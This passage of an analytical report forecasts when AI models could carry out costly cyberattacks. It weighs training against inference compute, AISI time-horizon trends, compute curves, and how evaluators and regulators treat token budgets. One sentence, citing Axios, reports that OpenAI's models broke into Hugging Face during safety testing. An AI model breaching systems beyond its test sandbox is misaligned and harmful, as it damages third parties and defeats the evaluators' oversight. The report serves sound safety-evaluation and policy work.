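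None of these rates comes from hacking tasks. The most striking figure for hacking comes from a single case reported by a security vendor. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tested seven publicly available models on one serious flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. The best of the older models ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. One model found it for $43 in July 2026, and another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24 in September. A tenfold fall every two months would cut the price a million-fold in a year, which nobody should expect. Because the test used only one flaw, a lucky run or a model that happened to suit that flaw could explain much of the fall. Xint also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells automated vulnerability discovery.

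### Exchanging training for inference

A developer can also improve performance by training a better model, so training and inference compute are partly interchangeable. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained networks of many sizes by having them play against themselves, and saved copies at different stages of training. Before each move, a network searched a tree of possible continuations, and Jones varied the size of that tree from 1 position to 512.

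For each tenfold increase in training compute, a network needed about 15 times less search to play equally well. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line:

log(search) ≈ constant − 1.2 × log(training)

The line ends when the tree has shrunk to a single position, because there is no search left to remove. It is also limited in the other direction, because each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its tree grew and eventually levelled off. Early versions of AlphaProof's network had a similar limit.

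Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at inference than in training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position. Training has to cover every position that might come up, but the network then plays better in all of them.

Suppose a small model costs $100 million to train and a large one costs $1 billion, and the small model can match the large one by using 15 times as much inference, at $15 per task instead of $1. The large model's savings on inference cover its extra training cost after about 64 million tasks. A company with a billion users will want the large model, while an attacker with a few hundred targets would do better with the small one and a larger inference budget.

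Language models seem to have a similar exchange rate. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson examined several techniques for using less compute in training and more in inference, or the reverse. One is to train a smaller model on more data than usual, so that generating each token takes less compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can cut compute by about a factor of 10, though this varies a good deal. Saving that much training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Ord's estimate in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* is the same rate in reverse, but it draws on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent evidence.

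Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis examines the trade between training and inference in reasoning models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a tenfold reduction in training requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). However, the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14 (about 1.2 orders of magnitude), which is almost exactly Jones's rate for Hex.

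Counting tokens tends to overstate the extra inference compute that models with less training need, because these models are usually smaller and use less computation per token. If size grows with the square root of training compute, a common rule of thumb, the larger models use about 3.2 times as much computation per token, and the smaller ones need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute in total as the larger ones. Both the token and compute estimates compare averages over different models, not one model at several budgets.

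How well inference substitutes for training also depends on the task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day, having trained the larger model with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier benchmark, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks, so extra inference is a poor substitute for training on those.

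### Why question-answering curves flatten sooner

Ruiloba Portilla found that performance plateaued in models from every period studied, although newer models could usually use more tokens first. If performance always plateaued, a weaker model could make up for missing training with inference only up to a fixed point. But all ten models in AISI's capture-the-flag tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. In AISI's study of its two simulated attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau.

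Most of the benchmarks in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis consist of questions that a model answers by reasoning alone. Once it has recalled what it knows and worked through the argument, further thought adds no new facts. In a cyber task, each command returns information that the model could not have worked out in advance, such as a password or an error message. An attack with dozens of steps can also take tens of millions of tokens, compared with thousands for a science question, so the curve is unlikely to flatten within an ordinary budget.

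McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger token budget helped more when models were told whether their answers were right. On the same Humanity's Last Exam questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. Four of the six models still plateaued with feedback, compared with five without it. Cyber tasks usually have this kind of feedback built in.

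The two analyses also measure different things. McFadyen and colleagues gave the same model more inference compute and kept its best result, so their curves can't fall. Ruiloba Portilla grouped finished benchmark runs by the number of tokens they used. A model may use many tokens because it is doing badly on the task, which would lower the average at high token counts and make the plateau appear to start earlier than it does.

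Gains from inference can also stop on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the simulated network attack, and AISI notes that some software engineering results from METR suggest that gains don't always continue at high budgets. Cyber tasks probably let a model use more inference before it plateaus than question answering does, but they are also long and difficult, and the smaller gpt-oss model gained least per token on long, difficult tasks. Jones's 15-fold figure comes from a board game and Ruiloba Portilla's 14-fold figure from a science quiz, so neither is a safe estimate of how much inference a weaker model would need to match a stronger one at hacking.

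## Forecasting from benchmark trends or from compute curves

Forecasters can't use compute trade-offs measured on a board game and a science quiz to predict when models will gain a hacking capability, so they need measurements of hacking itself. They can compare successive models at the same inference budget and extend the trend, or run one model at many budgets and measure how its performance changes.

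### Extending a trend

A trend forecast needs a set of tasks, an estimate of how long each takes a human expert, and results for models released over a long enough period. AISI's cyber trend supplies the first three steps of the procedure:

1. Run each model on every task, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task.
2. Fit a curve of success against human task time, and find the length at which success is 80%. This is the model's 80% time horizon.
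3. Take the models that led the field when they came out, and fit an exponential curve to their horizons by release date.
4. Extend the curve until it reaches the length of task that matters.

By this method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The fourth step is the forecaster's, not AISI's, because AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The horizon would take 35 months to grow from 2 hours to 40 hours at the older rate, and 20 months at the newer one. AISI checked whether any single model was driving the February result, and found that leaving out any one of them gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This doesn't test whether the pace will last. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon came out well above the trend, and in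 May AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's test set also has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token cap, so the results don't show where it begins to fail. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. METR's separate data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, which is one reason to trust the general pace despite these limits.

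### Was Mythos Preview exceptional?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

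Epoch AI reached no such conclusion about finding vulnerabilities. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, after some companies got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. On curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Better models and more spending both increase the number of flaws found, so a trend in that number can't separate their effects.

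The index has a milder form of the same problem, because its benchmarks count success in different ways. AISI's tests use the success rate of a single attempt. Anthropic's test on smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) counts any success in eight attempts, and OpenAI's simulated networks count any success in 16. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score 10%, 57% and 81% under these three rules. Comparing two models on one benchmark is still fair, but the combined score doesn't correspond to any particular budget.

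### The same trend at twenty times the budget

In July 2026 AISI published time horizons for budgets of up to 50 million tokens. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

Using 20 times as many tokens made the horizon 7 times longer. That is about 2.8 doublings, which would take 13 months at 4.7 months per doubling. A forecaster's choice of token budget therefore moves the forecast date by more than a year, nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate of how far ahead of trend Mythos Preview was.

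The growth rate of the time horizon also depends on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at the smaller budget. If the doubling time is 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would be 2.9 months at the larger one, and the sevenfold gap between the two horizons would grow to about twentyfold in a year. Subtracting a fixed 13 months therefore can't correct a low-budget forecast.

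The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one because it lies beyond the longest task that AISI described in May, so it depends on extending the fitted curve. AISI also reports a result well inside the range of its tasks, in which the same 20-fold increase in tokens took one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. With the larger budget, that model could handle longer tasks than the best models could at the standard budget.

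Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising spending per task. Models are doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, and they are using more compute relative to the human cost of a given task. AISI's figures can be roughly split this way. Of the twentyfold increase in tokens, a factor of seven accompanies the longer tasks, and the remaining factor of about three is extra compute per hour of human work. At the $0.85 per million tokens that AISI's long Opus runs cost, the model's cost for work that would take an expert an hour rises from about $1 to about $3, so cost alone won't stop this kind of scaling soon.

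### How many tokens a longer task takes

Written as a formula, AISI's power law for its 78 cyber tasks and METR's 211 software tasks is

N(t) = c · t<sup>β</sup>, with β between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here t is the time a skilled human needs, N is the fewest tokens that any agent used in a successful run, and c is a constant. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an evaluator may conclude that an agent lacks skill when it only ran out of tokens.

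If tokens were the only limit, the formula implies that a token budget 20 times as large would allow tasks 20 times as long when β is 1, and about 72 times as long when β is 0.7. The measured horizon grew only sevenfold, so something else was also limiting the models. N is the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed, whereas an 80% horizon requires one model to succeed four times out of five.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found the same split in a set of mathematical programming problems. The tokens needed per correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that they would grow faster, as they might in an inefficient search. But the chance of success fell exponentially with human solving time, reaching 50% at only a few hours. Poor reliability limited the models before the compute needed for search did.

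Extending the power law very far is risky. AISI illustrates it with thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These round numbers rise faster than the fitted formula. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so even with β = 1 the formula gives about 40 times the tokens, while the round numbers give about a thousand times. The round numbers may describe typical runs instead of those that use the fewest tokens, but a forecaster estimating the tokens needed for week-long attacks would get very different answers from them and from the formula.

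### The case for curves

To forecast from a compute curve, a forecaster finds the budget at which one model's success rate reaches a worrying level, then works out who can afford it. If the success rate is still below that level at the largest budget tested, the forecaster has to extend the curve.

Noam Brown's main argument for this approach is that a single score hides both what a model can do and how fast that is changing. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, he proposed that developers also revise their preparedness frameworks (their own rules for handling dangerous capabilities) to account for realistic high-compute use.

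In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Cerruti argues that an attacker can write many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve them and move compute towards whatever seems to be working. Heavy spending is rational if the payoff is large enough. Cerruti wants every safety claim to state the attacker budget and conditions it covers, so that "safe" always means safe against a specified level of effort. McFadyen and colleagues add that the cheap end of the curve also matters because it shows what people with little money can do.

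#### Cost

Compute curves are expensive to measure. AISI's capture-the-flag data include five attempts at each of 71 tasks. At a billion tokens per attempt and $0.85 per million tokens, those 355 attempts could cost up to $300,000 per model. The cost also grows as models improve, because evaluators need longer tasks to find where a better model fails. If tokens rise in proportion to task length and the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, testing at the frontier takes about six times as many tokens each year. The price per token would have to fall just as fast to keep the total cost constant.

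Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that sharply rising compute costs are already putting pressure on evaluators, and that some now get far less time with a model before its release. Long hacking tests also need secure isolation. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026.

#### Shapes that fit equally well

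The more basic difficulty is that the measured part of a curve may not determine the rest. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time with 1 million tokens and 30% of the time with 10 million. The table shows three simple curves that pass through both points, each giving the success rate as a function of the logarithm of the token budget.

| Shape of curve | 1 million | 3.2 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
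|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, leveling off at 50% | 10% | 19% | 30% | 45% | 49% |
| Straight line | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| S-shaped, leveling off at 100% | 10% | 18% | 30% | 62% | 86% |

Within the tested range, the curves differ by no more than about two points, far too little to detect with a few hundred attempts. At a billion tokens, they differ by 37 points. *EdgeBench* (2026) uses S-shaped curves like these to describe how agents' scores rise with time spent on a task, but forecasters still have to estimate where the curves level off.

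McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the tested range from the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log<sub>10</sub> 2

If success rises from 40% at 25 million tokens to 43% at 50 million, then g is about 10 points per tenfold increase. With 355 attempts, that estimate depends on about 11 attempts that succeeded between 25 and 50 million tokens, so the true slope could easily be 50% smaller or 50% larger.

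Steep early gains are also a poor guide to later progress. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how agents' solutions to open-ended problems improved as they used more tokens. The agents improved quickly at first, then slowed so much that fresh, independent attempts became a better use of tokens than continuing the same one. Human contestants in past competitions, by contrast, kept improving.

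#### Compute beyond what training used

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests that a compute curve might bend at the maximum compute the model was allowed per task during reinforcement learning. The model may learn to use only that much, or it may keep improving with far more. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

To keep a few unusually long tasks from distorting the definition, Tillman sets the boundary, N, so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that each used no more than N. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond it. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope, p, compares the actual gain with the gain that the earlier curve f would predict, so that performance at a larger compute C is

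f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose a model scores 40% at N and had been gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. At 100 times N, it would score 60% if p is 1, 50% if p is 0.5 and 40% if p is zero. Tillman thinks p was close to zero for early reasoning models such as o1, and that laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only in the last year or so. He expects it to work best in areas such as mathematics and cyber, where a model can recognize partial progress.

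If he is right, knowing the training budget would help anyone extending a curve, but people outside the laboratories don't know it. An evaluator whose tests all stay below N can't tell whether the model will keep improving, and a curve for last year's model may be misleading because its developer hadn't yet learned to push past N.

### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

AISI is developing methods to predict performance at high compute budgets from runs that use less compute, and lists this as an open question. Existing methods work best when the larger run just repeats the smaller one many times.

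In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found statistical flaws in the standard ways of fitting coverage curves. These flaws matter most when data are scarce. They propose using more of the sampling budget on harder problems, which largely determine coverage at very large numbers of attempts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the related risk that a model which behaves well in a small test will do something dangerous once it receives billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the dangerous behavior, then use the largest probabilities to forecast the risk across orders of magnitude more queries. Like the coverage methods, their method has to assume that untested cases continue the pattern of the most extreme tested ones.

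Predicting how one long attempt will go is much harder. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested this by showing forecasters the first 5% to 20% of an AI research agent's run and asking them to predict the rest. None of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a specialized curve-fitting network beat the simplest forecast, that the agent's best score would stay where it was. An agent's progress comes in steps separated by long flat stretches, and the language models kept predicting gains that never came.

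Several runs of the same task were more informative when the forecaster, GPT-5.6 Sol, read them together. It could then rank tasks by their remaining room for improvement, and the measured quality of its ranking rose from 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight. An evaluator could use such a ranking to choose which tasks to give expensive runs. These were research tasks, so the method still needs to be tested on hacking tasks.

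Evaluators can also save money by stopping runs early when they are clearly going to fail or succeed. *EarlyEval* (2026) trained classifiers on public records of past agents' runs to predict the outcomes of a new agent's runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, it could stop about 35% of runs early with 95% accuracy. This saved about a third of the input tokens and changed each agent's measured score by an average of 1.1 points. The savings could pay for larger budgets elsewhere. But the classifiers learn from runs with ordinary limits, so they could wrongly stop an agent that would have recovered later, and high-budget tests are meant to detect those late recoveries.

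Rescoring finished runs with a lower limit is reliable and takes little compute, but it can't show how a model would perform with a higher limit. Kassianik and colleagues warn against reading much into the nearly flat result for DeepSeek v4 Pro on Cybench, because they had given that model a low limit from the start and so had little extra spending to analyze.

Tasks that no model can yet solve are also hard to forecast, because scores that are all zero show no trend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models hints, which can lift their scores above zero, and fits accuracy to both model capability and hint level. This joint fit predicted benchmark accuracy better than capability alone. An evaluator could try this on exploits by revealing where the flaw is, then how to trigger it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* leaves safety tests to future work, and only one of its five model families was a controlled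 series trained on a single data recipe.

### What one model's curve leaves out

A compute curve, however accurate, describes a single model that will soon be out of date. A forecaster extending Claude Opus 4.6's curve on ExploitGym would have predicted about 15 exploits at any budget. Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6, solved 157 tasks. A trend across several models might anticipate such an improvement because it includes similar improvements between earlier models.

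A benchmark trend also reflects the effects of causes that nobody has identified. Better training data, better scaffolds and new algorithms all affect the results of successive models, so a forecaster doesn't have to predict each one separately. But the forecast fails when those causes change.

Slower growth in compute could delay some capability milestones by years. Time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In a formal model of AI progress based on these trends, horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth, assuming that progress in algorithms depends on investment in compute. If compute grows more slowly, as OpenAI's own projections imply, the model's forecast for month-long tasks at 80% reliability is seven years later than a simple extension of the trend.

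That delay depends on the strong assumption that there is no feedback loop in which AI systems quickly improve AI software without much more hardware. If there is such a loop, horizons could keep growing after compute growth slows. The supporting experiments are limited. Still, the argument gives forecasters a useful check, because extending a trend line for five years also means predicting five years of investment in compute.

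### Combining date and budget

The two methods measure different slopes of the same surface. Success depends on the length of the task, the date of the model and the budget, so a forecast should include all three. AISI's July figures are enough for a simple version. Let the 80% horizon be

H(m, B) = 2 hours × 2<sup>m/4.7</sup> × (B / 2.5 million)<sup>0.65</sup>

where m is the number of months since July 2026 and B is the token budget per attempt. The exponent 0.65 is the one that turns 20 times the tokens into 7 times the horizon. For the chance of success on a task of length t, a convenient choice is

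S = 1 / (1 + t / 4H)

This gives 80% when t equals H, and doubling the length of the task halves the odds of success.

Suppose a government is worried about an exploit that would take an expert 160 hours, a month of full-time work, and wants to know when an attempt will have an even chance of success. A poor attacker can spend $50 per attempt and a rich one $1,000. At a round price of $1 per million tokens, they can buy 50 million and 1 billion tokens respectively. The rich attacker's budget is 20 times the largest in AISI's figures, so the table gives three versions: the gains continue, continue at half the rate (an exponent of 0.325), or stop at 50 million tokens.

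| Forecast | Chance of success, July 2026 | Months until 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard trend, 2.5 million tokens | 5% | 20 |
| Poor attacker, 50 million | 26% | 7 |
| Rich attacker, 1 billion, gains continue | 71% | already passed |
| Rich attacker, 1 billion, half the rate | 48% | less than 1 |
| Rich attacker, 1 billion, gains stop | 26% | 7 |

The standard trend is too slow for both attackers because it assumes a budget of 2.5 million tokens, which cost only $2.50. For the poor attacker, the most important uncertainty is how fast new models improve. If the horizon at 50 million tokens doubles every 2.9 months, the wait falls from seven months to between four and five. If it doubles every 8 months, AISI's older estimate, the wait rises to twelve. Prices matter too, since the poor attacker could afford a billion tokens after about 16 months if token prices fall tenfold a year. For the rich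 attacker, the shape of today's compute curve matters more. A government worried mainly about other states should therefore pay for a few very large runs, while one worried about ordinary criminals should put more effort into tracking new models and prices.

The rich attacker could also spend the $1,000 on 20 attempts of 50 million tokens each. The extra attempts would help if the 26% chance applies to every such task, but not if the model always solves some of them and never solves the others.

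These dates illustrate the method and are not reliable predictions. The task is 13 times longer than the longest in AISI's suite. The formula also lets the success rate approach 100% on any task if the budget is large enough, so a real forecast needs to cap the success rate on tasks beyond a model's ability. A better version would let the exponent change with the date, since newer models gain more from large budgets. It would also be tested on past data, by fitting the surface to older models and measuring how well it predicts newer ones at several budgets. Nobody appears to have published such a test for hacking tasks.

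### How evaluators and regulators treat budgets

AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports reliability and reach at each. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which a larger budget no longer brings new tasks within a model's reach. For long-term trends, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models under the same protocol across a wide, shared range of budgets, which would give a trend line for each budget instead of a single one.

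The laboratories' published results are less uniform. In the cyber tests that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag exercise 16 times and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. This measure accounts for attackers who try repeatedly. But readers can't work out the compute budget from the number of attempts unless the laboratory also reports how long each attempt could be, and 12 short attempts may miss a solution that one long attempt would find.

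Laws have mostly used training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup>, along with a revenue threshold. Ord argues that inference scaling weakens such rules. In his example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>.

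The exchange rates measured so far make his figure plausible. Cutting training compute a thousandfold would take about 16,000 times as much inference at Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 25-fold per tenfold saving, and about 2,700 times as much at the 14-fold rate implied by the token counts. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that a model could use that much more inference before its performance plateaus, and concludes that training thresholds remain useful if they allow for some gain from inference. That conclusion is weaker for hacking tasks, where performance seems to plateau later. The analysis grew out of a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

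Ord doesn't want to abandon thresholds either, since the most capable models will probably still be the ones with the most training. He suggests that regulators could add a lower threshold, such as 10<sup>24</sup>, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference. That would catch more of the risky models but make the rule more complicated. Or they could regulate by measured capability, with tests that assume a large inference budget. SB 53 does not allow this, but he notes that the AI Act already does, because it lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk based on what it can do.

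According to Ord, the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out the Act's requirements for the most advanced models, goes beyond a training threshold and requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risk. Cerruti's labels would be one way to do that. A developer might report that a model succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts at a certain class of exploit when given up to 50 million tokens, a named scaffold and feedback from a working test program. A regulator could then compare that budget with what a likely attacker can afford, and ask for a new test when a better scaffold appears or prices fall far enough to change the comparison.
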